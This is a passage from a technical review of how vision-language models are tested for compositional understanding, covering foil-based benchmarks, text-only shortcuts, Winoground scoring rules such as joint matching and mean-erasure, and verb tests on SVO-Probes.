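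Under their stricter rule, a model passes an item only if the original caption $c$ and the hard positive $c_p$ both outscore the foil $c_n$:

$$s(c,v) > s(c_n,v) \quad\text{and}\quad s(c_p,v) > s(c_n,v)$$

Two of the six possible rankings of three captions satisfy this, so chance is 1/3. The results for replacements were:

| Model | Original caption beats foil | Both true captions beat foil |
|---|---|---|
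| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| DAC-LLM (CLIP trained further on rewritten captions and foils) | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| CLIP trained further on foils and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| People | 97% | 97% |
| Chance | 50% | 33.3% |

DAC-LLM scores 26 points higher than CLIP on the usual measure, but only 2 points higher under the stricter rule. Its average match score is 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the foils and 0.131 for the hard positives, so true alterations lower the score slightly more than false ones. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every small alteration made the caption false. Giving a lower score to any caption that looked altered was therefore enough to reduce the loss. Adding hard positives to the training data helped, as the third row shows, but what a model learned from swaps did not carry over to replacements.

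Foil training looks better in the results for swaps. DAC-LLM scored 72.0% on the usual measure and 61.1% on the stricter one, against 60.5% and 49.6% for CLIP, so it led by 11.5 points on both. However, these foils come from ARO's attribute test, on which Vera scored 82.59% without pictures. "The open door and the crouched cat" is as plausible as the original caption, but "the open cat and the crouched door" is not, so a model that had learned plausibility would pass the stricter test too.

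*EViL-Probe* (Bexte, Horbach and Zesch, 2024) is a benchmark that combines 55 datasets, nine of which test hard positives by pairing two true captions for the same photograph, such as "two dogs" and "two animals". A model gets an item right only if it classifies both captions correctly, so a model that accepts every caption passes all the pairs of true captions but fails all the others. The models tested were near chance on many of the benchmark's 18 categories, and nouns were the only category that all of them handled fairly well.

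### Training a text-only model on the test

Vera and LLaMA2 can exploit only regularities they have already learned. A benchmark may have others specific to it, which a model could learn from training data made in the same way. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for these with a procedure they call the Test-set Stress-Test. They split a benchmark's items into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. They do this five times, testing on a different part each time, so that the model answers every item without having trained on it. The gain over its score before training estimates how much it could learn from the benchmark's text.

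Brown and colleagues applied the test to question-answering benchmarks rather than foils:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7% | 42.7% | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects and depth in images) | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 |
| MMMU (questions that need expert knowledge) | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

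The two benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases. An ordinary text-only test can miss such patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

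Models can learn these patterns without access to the test itself. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a generative model for video, on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the first increase would probably conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

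Each item also gets its own score, so designers can see which items to rewrite or remove. Brown and colleagues used simple answer statistics to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. The trained model then scored 16.7 points higher with video than without it, up from 12.4, whereas removing as many questions at random left the gap at 12.4. A small gain on the Stress-Test does not prove that a benchmark is free of text-only shortcuts, because a stronger text-only model might learn more. The test also cannot find shortcuts that involve the picture.

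### Altering the picture as well

*CompoSET* (October 2026) addresses shortcuts in the pictures. In Winoground and similar benchmarks, the two pictures in an item differ in 97% of their pixels on average, so a model may match them to their captions by differences in setting. *CompoSET*'s edits to generated pictures, such as turning a red metal tin blue, change 8% of the pixels on average. A reviewer checked every edit and discarded 22.4% of them, leaving 1,776 items.

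All 22 dual encoders scored below the 16.7% chance level on Group Score. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, reached 13.9%, although it scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier two-image benchmark. *CompoSET* attributes such differences to the uncontrolled pictures in earlier tests. That is plausible, but the scenes in CompoSET may also be harder, since they contain about 21 objects on average, compared with 6 in BiVLC.

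NegCLIP scored 7.0%, slightly below the 7.8% of a CLIP baseline that was not trained on foils. That baseline uses smaller image patches and was trained on a larger dataset. The CLIP model with the same patch size as NegCLIP scored 4.4%, so training on foils may have helped a little, but far less than NegCLIP's results on older benchmarks suggest.

*CompoSET* can also distinguish detecting a colour from binding (linking each colour to the right object). The 22 models score between 17.2% and 52.4% when an edit gives one object a new colour, but 21 of them score 5.8% or less when it swaps the colours of two objects. A high score on the first kind of edit is evidence that a model uses colour, but not that it knows which object has which colour.

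### What a high score can support

Some test designs pass these checks. The two-image format gives no points to a model that scores only the caption, and editing the picture removes most differences in setting. A test can also use combinations for which neither caption is more natural. *AUTO-COMP* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) assigns colours to everyday objects at random, generates a picture for each combination, and swaps the colours to make the foil, so the two captions have the same words. A language model given only the captions chose correctly 51.2% of the time with two objects (chance is 50%) and 17.4% with three (chance is 16.7%). People scored about 96%.

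That text-only model had no training on the items, so a Stress-Test might still find a bias in the captions. Only 26.4% of the two-object colour captions with a plain white background led to a picture that passed the automatic checks. If the image generator draws usual colours more reliably than unusual ones, usual colours will be overrepresented in the remaining true captions. The text-only model's near-chance result suggests any such effect is small.

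On these items, dual encoders scored 55% to 76% with two objects and at most about 20% with three. Three generative models scored 88% to 90% with two and 82% to 90% with three. One of them, Gemma 3, had also been used to check the colours in the pictures, which may have favoured it, but the other two did about as well. In *CompoSET*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older generative model from Anthropic, had a Group Score of 42.5% on a sample of 200 items. It chose between two options at a time, shown in both orders because some models favour an option for its position. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, picked the right picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second.

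Scores like these are good evidence that a model uses information about which colour belongs to which object, since no known property of the captions alone would produce them. Other designs that survive a text-only check provide narrower evidence. VALSE's coreference items, such as "Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No.", are meant to test whether a model knows what "they" refers to. Bexte and colleagues found that the items don't really require this, because a model can use the picture to answer the question about the zoo and ignore the first sentence.

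Testing generalisation requires more varied foils. Sbrolli and colleagues also gave models captions with every combination of a picture's two objects and two colours, including repetitions such as "a red cube and a red sphere". Qwen2.5-VL, which had scored about 90% on the swaps, fell to 66.0% on pictures with plain backgrounds. Part of the fall is due to the increase from one foil to 15, which lowers chance to 6.3%, but people did as well as before. Qwen2.5-VL's score on the swaps is therefore evidence that it can tell a caption from its swapped version, but not that it has a general ability to link colours to objects.

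## Low matching scores caused by the test

A low matching score may come from a test's auxiliary demands rather than a missing ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when it has to show that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

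Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare machines with people need to distinguish what a system can do on a test from what it knows. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did expect objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which supported the original conclusion that chimpanzees can't learn human language.

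Both outcomes also occur with machines. Some image classifiers label patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. In another experiment that Firestone discusses, nine networks learned to tell whether two shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same. The networks had the same two possible answers as people, so a restricted choice of labels can't explain this failure.

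A low matching score should be checked the same way, by removing the test's extra demands and seeing whether the model still fails. Researchers have done this for Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions made of the same words. They set aside unsuitable items, reworded the captions and changed the scoring rule.

### What Winoground's items demand

Diwan and colleagues reviewed all 400 items and tagged those that require something other than compositionality, the ability to work out what a phrase means from its words and their arrangement. One person assigned the tags, the others checked them, and the group discussed every disagreement. Only 171 items received no tag. Some of the other 229 received more than one, so the numbers below add up to more than 400.

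| Tag | Items | Example | CLIP's Group Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | "there is a mug in some grass" | 8.2% |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | Working out from steam which cup somebody filled first | 3.9% |
| Unusual image | 56 | A sad lollipop and a surprised one | 5.4% |
| Unusual text | 50 | "the brave in the face of fear" | 10.0% |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | "the person with the kids is sitting", true of both images | 13.0% |
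| Visually difficult | 38 | The colour of a woman's eyes | 0% |
| Non-compositional | 30 | "leaves" as a noun in one caption and a verb in the other | 33.3% |

Several of these demands could make a model fail even though it understands word order. A model that receives images at low resolution may not be able to see the woman's eye colour. One of the reasoning items requires reading the French words "chaud" and "froid" in a picture and knowing that they mean hot and cold. On the ambiguous items, only someone who sees both pairs can tell which caption fits which image better. Winoground's crowd workers saw only one pair at a time, so even a perfect judge could have failed those items. Models give graded scores, which may be why CLIP does slightly better on the ambiguous items than on the untagged ones, although the difference is based on six passes out of 46.

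The non-compositional items inflate scores instead. A model can tell a banana split from other things that split without understanding word order, and CLIP scores twice the chance level of 16.7% on these items.

Unsuitable items explain some individual failures, but not the low overall score. On the 171 untagged items, CLIP's Group Score is 8.2%, almost the same as the 8% that Thrush and colleagues reported for the whole benchmark. The fusion encoders UNITER and LXMERT score 7.0% and 4.1%, so all three models are still below chance.

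Another possible explanation for low scores is that the two captions are too alike. Diwan and colleagues tested this by adding paraphrases, such as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen" for "a human viewing a cat on a screen", and combining their match scores with those of the originals. They chose the weight of the paraphrases to maximise the Group Score on the benchmark itself, but CLIP's Group Score rose only from 9.5% to 9.75%, and UNITER's from 7.25% to 8.25%.

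In a third experiment, Diwan and colleagues had each model rank all 800 Winoground images for every caption. A model can often place the right image in the top ten by recognising the objects, without telling the image apart from its partner. CLIP did this for 81.3% of captions, UNITER for 55.3% and LXMERT for 26.5%. LXMERT often fails to connect a caption with either image of its item, so its low Group Score is weak evidence of how it handles word order in particular. Diwan and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few images, about 180,000 against CLIP's 400 million. CLIP usually ranks the right image in the top ten but fails to tell it apart from its partner.

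### Scoring both pairs together

Instead of Group Score's four separate comparisons, *Test-Time Matching* proposes a single one between the two possible ways of pairing the images with the captions, a rule it calls GroupMatch. An item passes if the true pairing has the higher total score:

$$s(C_0,I_0) + s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_1,I_0) + s(C_0,I_1)$$

In the earlier Winoground example, image 0 scored 0.30 with caption 0 and 0.28 with caption 1, while image 1 scored 0.33 and 0.34. The item failed on Group Score because caption 0 scored higher with the wrong image. Under joint matching, the item passes because the true pairing totals 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64 and the swapped pairing totals 0.28 + 0.33 = 0.61.

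An item that passes Group Score also passes joint matching, because adding the two Text Score inequalities gives the joint matching inequality. Switching to joint matching therefore never lowers a model's score, but it also raises the score expected from guessing. Two images and two captions can be paired in only two ways, and random scores favour each equally often, so chance rises from 1/6 under Group Score to 1/2. For $k$ images and $k$ captions there are $k!$ pairings, so chance is $1/k!$, compared with $(k-1)!/(2k-1)!$ for Group Score.

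The last two columns below rescale the Winoground results so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Group Score | Joint matching | Group Score, rescaled | Joint matching, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% | −11 | 20 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% | −8 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% | 64 | 83 |
| Chance | 16.7% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Much of SigLIP's jump from 10.25% to 67% comes from the easier rule rather than a hidden ability. A model that paired 34% of the items correctly and guessed at random on the rest would also reach 67%. But some of the gain is real, because SigLIP's scores contain information about the pairing that Group Score doesn't detect.

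*Test-Time Matching* concludes that GPT-4.1 surpasses the human score of 85.5%, but it compares the model's joint-matching score with people's Group Score. The crowd workers' joint-matching score would be at least 85.5%, and probably higher. The paper defends the comparison on the grounds that developers can convert one score into the other by training the model further on the pairings it has already chosen, until all four comparisons agree with them. This training makes the scores consistent with the model's choices but adds no evidence that those choices reflect understanding. People could also make their answers consistent in this way.

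The paper takes its title from a different procedure. The model pairs up all the items, and the procedure keeps only the pairings with the largest margins, typically 15% to 30% of the items at first. The model trains on these as if they were correct, and the cycle repeats with a lower required margin. This raises SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground from 67% to 72.5% without access to the correct answers.

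The extra 5.5 points came after the model trained on the test's own images and captions, so they are not evidence of what the pretrained model could do zero-shot. Self-training also raises scores where changing the metric has no effect. WhatsUp, a test of spatial prepositions, pairs one image with several captions, so joint matching and Group Score are the same rule. Self-training still improved accuracy on it by up to 85.7% in relative terms. Either the models had information that their zero-shot scores did not show, or they learned something from the test items, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

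### Knowing that the pairs match one to one

Unlike Group Score, joint matching uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. Whether this is a fair aid depends on what the test is for.

The guarantee is true of every Winoground item, and for the ambiguous items it is the only way to identify the right answer. It also prevents a model from failing because one image scores higher with every caption, a problem unrelated to word order.

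One objection to joint matching is that a model can succeed by elimination, just as someone who recognises only one of two photographs can still label both correctly. Anudeep and Poddar construct a case in which image 0 scores 0.4 with caption 0 and 0.2 with caption 1, while image 1 scores 0.3 and 0.2. Both images score higher with caption 0, so the model would choose the wrong caption for image 1 if asked about it alone. But the correct pairing totals 0.6 and the swapped one 0.5, so joint matching counts the item as a success.

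*Test-Time Matching* also tests models without grouping the images and captions by item. The model must then assign all of a benchmark's captions to all of its images at once, still one to one. SigLIP-B16's accuracy falls from 67% to 44.4% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 39.6% on MMVP-VLM, another benchmark of paired images. On ColorSwap, where the captions exchange the colours of objects, it stays at 88%. These falls overstate how much the grouping helps, because the model also has to choose among hundreds of candidates instead of two. With 800 captions to choose from on Winoground, 44.4% is far above chance.

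Joint matching fairly tests whether a model's scores carry information about which image goes with which caption, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can judge a single caption, which is what people need when they check a description of one photograph. A comparison with humans would also have to tell people that each image goes with exactly one caption.

### The offset between the two images

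Anudeep and Poddar explain exactly how an item can pass joint matching and fail Group Score. Their argument applies to dual encoders such as CLIP. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the two image vectors and $v_0$ and $v_1$ the two caption vectors, all of length 1, so that cosine similarity is just the dot product. The mean of the captions and half their difference are

$$\bar v = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_0+v_1), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_0-v_1)$$

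The mean contains what the captions share, such as the mug and the grass, and the difference contains what separates them. Since $v_0 = \bar v + d$ and $v_1 = \bar v - d$, the scores of image $i$ are

$$s(C_0,I_i) = a_i + b_i, \qquad s(C_1,I_i) = a_i - b_i$$

with $a_i = u_i \cdot \bar v$ and $b_i = u_i \cdot d$. Here $a_i$ measures how well the image fits the shared content, and the sign of $b_i$ shows which caption it favours. All the scoring rules follow from these numbers:

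- An item passes on Text Score if $b_0 > 0 > b_1$, meaning that each image favours its own caption.
- It passes joint matching if $b_0 - b_1 > 0$.
- It passes on Image Score if $b_0 - b_1 > |a_0 - a_1|$.

$|a_0 - a_1|$ is the offset between the two images. In the worked example, $a_0$ is 0.29 and $a_1$ is 0.335, so the offset is 0.045. $b_0$ is 0.01 and $b_1$ is −0.005, so $b_0 - b_1$ is 0.015, which is smaller than the offset. The item fails on Image Score because image 1 fits the shared content better, even though each image scores higher with its correct caption.

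Anudeep and Poddar remove the offset with an operation called mean-erasure, which subtracts from each image vector its component along $\bar v$. This sets $a_i$ to zero. It leaves $b_i$ alone, because $\bar v$ and $d$ are perpendicular:

$$\bar v \cdot d = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\lVert v_0\rVert^2 - \lVert v_1\rVert^2\right) = 0$$

The new scores of image $i$ are $b_i$ and $-b_i$, each divided by the length of what remains of the image vector. This length is positive, so each image still scores higher with the same caption as before, and Text Score stays the same. If an item passes on Text Score, $b_0$ is positive and $b_1$ is negative. Caption 0 then has a positive score with image 0 and a negative one with image 1, and caption 1 has the reverse. Each caption therefore scores higher with the right image, and the item passes on Group Score. An item that fails on Text Score still fails on Group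 Score.

The corrected Group Score therefore equals the original Text Score. No correction that leaves each image's choice of caption unchanged can produce a higher Group Score, because an example must pass Text Score to pass Group Score. For CLIP ViT-B/32, Group Score rises from 9% to 31%. Four other CLIP and SigLIP models gain between 21 and 27 points.

The chance score also rises, from 1/6 to 1/4, because the corrected Group Score depends on the same two comparisons as Text Score. The corrected 31% is only six points above chance. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 28.25%, which a model could reach by guessing on 400 items.

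The same decomposition gives the share of failures that the offset causes. CLIP ViT-B/32 fails on Image Score for 355 of the 400 items. In 213 of these (60%), the true pairing has the higher total, and only the offset causes the failure. In the other 142, the true pairing does not have the higher total. CLIP may not have understood the 213 items, because if $b_0$ and $b_1$ were pure noise and the offsets large, the true pairing would still have the higher total in about half of the failures by chance.

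The offset can also cause errors outside the test, because mean-erasure requires both captions in advance. When Anudeep and Poddar erased the mean of an unrelated pair of captions, Group Score fell to 7%, and the best of their fixed corrections, which do not depend on the particular pair, reached only 9.75%. Somebody who searches a photo collection with a single caption has no second caption to supply, so the offset can still put the wrong photograph first. It is a real defect in CLIP as a search tool, but poor evidence that CLIP cannot tell the captions apart.

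### Failures that remain

Neither mean-erasure nor joint matching changes the result of a test with one image and two captions, such as ARO or VALSE. The offset between images does not affect these tests, so low scores on them need another explanation.

After mean-erasure, CLIP ViT-B/32 still fails 69% of Winoground items because it scores the wrong caption higher for at least one image. The failed items include one about who kisses whom and one about whether a picture shows more skiers or more snowboarders. The corrected Group Score is 35.5% when objects are swapped between the captions but 22.7% when relations are swapped, which is no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

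Unsuitable items can't explain this either. In Diwan and colleagues' results, CLIP's Text Score on the 171 untagged items is 30.4%, and Anudeep and Poddar's proof implies that its Group Score on those items would also be 30.4% after mean-erasure. With so few items, 30.4% is not clearly different from 25%. Even after removing the unsuitable items and the offset, CLIP's match scores contain little evidence that it uses word order.

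That conclusion is about the match score, and other parts of the network may contain more information. The generative model LLaVA-1.5-7B receives the features that CLIP ViT-L/14 computes for each patch of the image, before CLIP condenses them into one vector. Anudeep and Poddar measured a Text Score of 46.75% for LLaVA, against 28.25% for that CLIP model's match score. LLaVA also has a far larger language model to process the captions, so the gain may not come from the image features alone.

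Newer generative models fail much less often, even under the original rule. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) lists a Group Score of 46.0% for CLIP-FlanT5-XXL with VQAScore's yes-or-no question. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. That score rose to 66.0% when a program first listed who does what to whom in the captions and the model selected the relations it found in the picture. GPT-4.1 reaches 69.75% without this help. Qwen3-VL-8B is a small open model and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so both results probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

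The benchmark's flaws matter more for models at this level. GPT-4.1 fails joint matching on about 35 items. Winoground has 46 items with ambiguous captions and 38 with details that are hard to see, so these flaws could account for all of GPT-4.1's failures. An item-by-item breakdown would show whether they do. CLIP fails far too many items for these flaws to explain every failure.

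## Verbs: judging a caption against predicting a masked word

Two groups tested similar fusion encoders on the same pictures and reached opposite conclusions about whether the models understand verbs. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, used a matching test and concluded that the models fail to understand verbs. Beňová and colleagues instead hid the verb in the caption and found that the models usually filled it in. They concluded that the models understand verbs better than matching had suggested. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups turned the models' answers into percentages.

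### How SVO-Probes tests verbs

Hendricks and Nematzadeh built SVO-Probes from triplets of subject, verb and object, such as girl, lie, grass. The triplets come from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million web images with accompanying text, which was used to train many fusion encoders. Changing one word gives a contrasting triplet, such as girl, sit, grass. Hendricks and Nematzadeh searched the web for pictures of each triplet, and crowd workers checked the pictures and wrote a sentence for each. Other workers then checked whether the sentence about lying failed to fit the picture of sitting, and 68% of the pairs passed. The dataset has 421 verbs and over 48,000 image-sentence pairs.

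Unlike VALSE and ARO, SVO-Probes keeps the sentence the same and changes the picture, so a text-only model can't tell which picture matches, however natural or odd the sentence sounds.

The main model in the study closely follows ViLBERT and accepts pairs at the usual threshold of 50%.

| What differs in the false picture | True pairs accepted | False pairs rejected | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94.4% | 39.5% | 67.0% |
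| Verb | 93.8% | 27.8% | 60.8% |
| Object | 94.4% | 52.4% | 73.4% |

Verbs were also the hardest for the six other variants that Hendricks and Nematzadeh tested. Neither the frequency of the triplets in the training data nor similarity in meaning explained this. The replacement verbs were about as close in meaning to the originals (0.29 on a measure based on word vectors) as the replacement objects were (0.27). But that measure ignores how similar two actions look, and a girl lying on grass can look much like a girl sitting on it.

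### Filling in the hidden verb

Beňová and colleagues object that matching squeezes the whole picture and caption into summary vectors, where a change to one word is hard to trace. Their alternative, guided masking, uses the output that fusion encoders learn from masked-word prediction:

$$\vec{P} = f_{\text{lang}}(I, C')$$

Here $I$ is the image, $C'$ is the true caption with one word hidden, $f_{\text{lang}}$ is the model's masked-word output, and $\vec{P}$ gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The test has four steps:

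1. Hide the verb in a true caption, such as "A girl sitting on grass".
2. Give the model the picture and the remaining words, and take its five most probable predictions.
3. Reduce the predictions and the hidden verb to their dictionary forms, so that "sits" and "sitting" both become "sit".
4. Count a success if the hidden verb is among the five.

The test allows five predictions because several verbs can fit a picture. If the caption's verb is "jogging" and the model's first prediction is "running", the model has probably recognised the activity.

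Beňová and colleagues ran the test on 11,571 true pairs from SVO-Probes. They repeated it after hiding the image regions that show or overlap the subject, and again after hiding the whole image. They also tested BERT, the text-only language model that all four fusion encoders start from. They combined photographs of people in action from a second dataset, V-COCO, with the longer captions from COCO.

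| Model | SVO-Probes, full image | SVO-Probes, subject hidden | SVO-Probes, no image | V-COCO, full image | V-COCO, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 73.9% | 71.5% | 62.9% | 81.1% | 72.5% |
| LXMERT | 74.6% | 71.6% | 59.6% | 80.5% | 73.5% |
| UNITER | 74.4% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| VisualBERT | 74.3% | 72.2% | 59.9% | 80.2% | 74.8% |
| BERT | – | – | 36.1% | – | 58.5% |

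The paper's text puts the success rate on SVO-Probes at more than 75%, but the highest figure in its table is 74.6%.

### Two different averages

Beňová and colleagues also repeated the matching test on verbs. ViLBERT's accuracy was 46.3%, which they describe as below random guessing, and the other three models scored between 45.0% and 47.2%. The 74% figure appears to reverse this result.

However, the 46.3% and the original study's 60.8% are different kinds of average. Hendricks and Nematzadeh give true and false pairs equal weight. Beňová and colleagues count every pair once, and their data has 11,571 true pairs and 22,322 false ones. For ViLBERT, which accepted 95.4% of the true pairs and rejected 20.9% of the false ones, the two methods give

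$$\frac{95.4 + 20.9}{2} \approx 58.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.341 \times 95.4 + 0.659 \times 20.9 \approx 46.3$$

When every pair counts once, a model that always answers "match" scores 34%, and one that always answers "no match" scores 66%. This explains an odd result. ViLBERT's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.2% when Beňová and colleagues hid the whole image, because it then rejected almost every pair, true or false. Equal weighting removes the improvement:

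| Model | Every pair counts once: with image | Without image | Equal weighting: with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 46.3% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 51.5% |
| LXMERT | 45.0% | 55.3% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| UNITER | 47.2% | 43.1% | 58.6% | 53.2% |
| VisualBERT | 47.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 54.0% |

The rise comes from a weakness in the average that Beňová and colleagues chose. They recognise that the unequal class sizes cause it, but treat it as a weakness of matching tests. When the classes are weighted equally, all four models score above 50%, and the picture adds between 4 and 7 points.

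### A tendency to say "match"

A mean of 58% is still low, but it depends on two things: how well the model separates true pairs from false ones, and how readily it says "match". Signal detection theory measures them separately. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to models that answer yes or no when asked whether two photographs show the same animal. The formulas are

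$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the share of true pairs the model accepts, $F$ is the share of false pairs it accepts, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 means that the model can't tell true pairs from false ones. A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy for a model with no bias, and a $d'$ of 2 to 84%. A negative $c$ means that the model leans towards "match".

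For Hendricks and Nematzadeh's main model on verbs, $H$ is 0.938 and $F$ is 0.722, so $d'$ is 0.95 and $c$ is −1.06. With the same $d'$ and no bias, accuracy would be about 68% instead of 60.8%. The same calculation gives about 75% for subjects and 80% for objects. These figures are estimates because the calculation assumes that the scores of true and false pairs follow normal curves of equal width. They suggest that the model distinguishes verbs to some extent, but less well than nouns.

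The bias also appears with nouns. On the nouns in FOIL-it, the same model accepted 99.0% of the true captions and rejected only 11.8% of the foils.

Hendricks and Nematzadeh attribute this to the training data. Text on the web often describes its picture loosely, so a model may learn to accept pairs that are only roughly related. They trained the same model on COCO, whose captions people wrote to describe the images, and it rejected 55.5% of the false verb pairs, twice as many as before. They conclude that cleaner data makes a model more sensitive to fine differences. But the COCO model also accepted only 75.2% of all true pairs, which puts its $d'$ for verbs at about 0.82, slightly lower than before, so it accepted fewer pairs without getting better at telling verbs apart.

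### What guided masking measures

Guided masking avoids this bias because the model doesn't have to classify pairs as matching or not. But its 74% accuracy can't be compared with a matching score of 46% or 58%, because random guessing almost never finds the right verb in a vocabulary of thousands of words. The useful comparison is with the same model given no image. The image raises accuracy by 11 to 15 points on SVO-Probes and by 5 to 9 on V-COCO.

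The language prior contributes more. Without any picture, the four models beat BERT by 23 to 27 points on SVO-Probes. They had learned how captions are usually worded, and much of their training data comes from the same captions as the SVO-Probes triplets.

A gain of 11 to 15 points may understate how much the models use the picture, because the picture can't improve the score when a model can already predict the verb from the caption. Adding the picture reduced the share of verbs ViLBERT missed from 37.1% to 26.1%, which is about 30% fewer errors. LXMERT made 37% fewer.

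Allowing five guesses makes the test lenient. If a model's top five for "A girl [hidden] on grass" include both "sitting" and "lying", it passes whichever the girl is doing. And because all the captions are true, the model never has to reject a wrong verb. A stricter test would use the same sentence with two pictures, one of a girl lying down and one of a girl sitting, and compare the probability of "lying". The language prior would be the same for both, so any difference would come from the picture. SVO-Probes already has such pairs of pictures.

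Guided masking also works only for models trained to predict masked words, which excludes CLIP. That training may help with matching too. When Hendricks and Nematzadeh left it out, their model's mean score on verbs fell from 60.8% to 57.4%.

### Ranking the two pictures

A matching test can also avoid the bias towards "match" by comparing the scores a model gives two pictures with the same sentence. Hendricks and Nematzadeh considered this and decided against it because a model that gives the true picture 0.91 and the false one 0.90 would pass, even though it is wrong about the false picture. That is a good reason if the aim is to find out whether a model can judge a single pair. But a small difference that reliably favours the true picture is still evidence that the model distinguishes the verbs.

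Both later co-authored *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding*, which uses ranking on SVO-Probes so that it can include models without a yes-or-no output. *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025) uses ranking as well. Under this rule, where chance is 50%, the results for verbs look very different:

| Model | Subjects | Verbs | Objects |
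|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.6% | 79.0% | 88.1% |
| ALBEF (trained on 14 million images) | 89.4% | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Flamingo (a generative model) | 90.1% | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| X-VLM (also trained to locate objects) | 90.3% | 88.4% | 94.6% |

*Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) found similar results for a larger CLIP model: 86.87% for subjects, 81.45% for verbs and 88.78% for objects. These results support Hendricks and Nematzadeh's finding that verbs are harder than nouns, but not the broader claim that vision-language models can't distinguish verbs.

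These models are newer than ViLBERT, so the higher scores don't come from the scoring rule alone. Parcalabescu and colleagues tested ViLBERT under both rules on VALSE's items with a replaced verb, and it scored 52.6% with a threshold and 70.7% by ranking. But the text-only model GPT-2 reached 66.8% on the same items, so much of ViLBERT's ranking score could come from the wording. SVO-Probes rules out that explanation for CLIP's 81%.

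The pictures could still provide shortcuts. Two pictures from a web search differ in more than what the verb describes, and the workers wrote each sentence to fit the true picture, for example by changing "child" to "children" when the picture showed several. A model could then pick the right picture by the number of children.

Ranking can also fail for reasons unrelated to verbs. BLIP scored 48.8% on verbs in *Measuring Progress*, but it also scored 47.5% on objects, despite reaching 92.3% on FOIL-it's nouns in the same paper. BLIP clearly recognises objects, so its 48.8% is weak evidence of how well it understands verbs.

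### Begging and sitting

Some verbs depend on what a person intends as well as on what their body is doing. *CV-Probes* (Benova, Gregor and Gatt, 2024) used 27 such verbs, including "beg", "pray" and "hitchhike". In one example, the caption "A woman sits in the street with a cup in her hand" is true of two pictures, but "A woman begs for money in the street" is true of only one of them.

The models judged each pair separately. The table gives their results for captions that have verbs like "beg" and are shortened to little more than subject, verb and object. The $d'$ values are calculated from the two percentages.

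| | True captions accepted | False captions rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 29.9% | 77.8% | 0.2 |
| FLAVA | 96.6% | 12.9% | 0.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 47.0% | 91.2% | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 94.0% | 43.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 78.4% | 2.2 |
| People | 98.3% | 79.5% | 2.9 |

BLIP-2 rejected more false captions than people did, and LXMERT rejected almost as many, but both models also rejected more than half of the true captions. FLAVA was biased toward accepting captions, perhaps because its training did not include deliberately difficult false ones. GPT-4o, a generative model from 2024, came closest to people. People accepted about a fifth of the false captions, which suggests that some of the pictures are ambiguous. The dataset has only 117 true pairs with verbs like "beg", so small differences between models mean little.

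### Verbs in generative models

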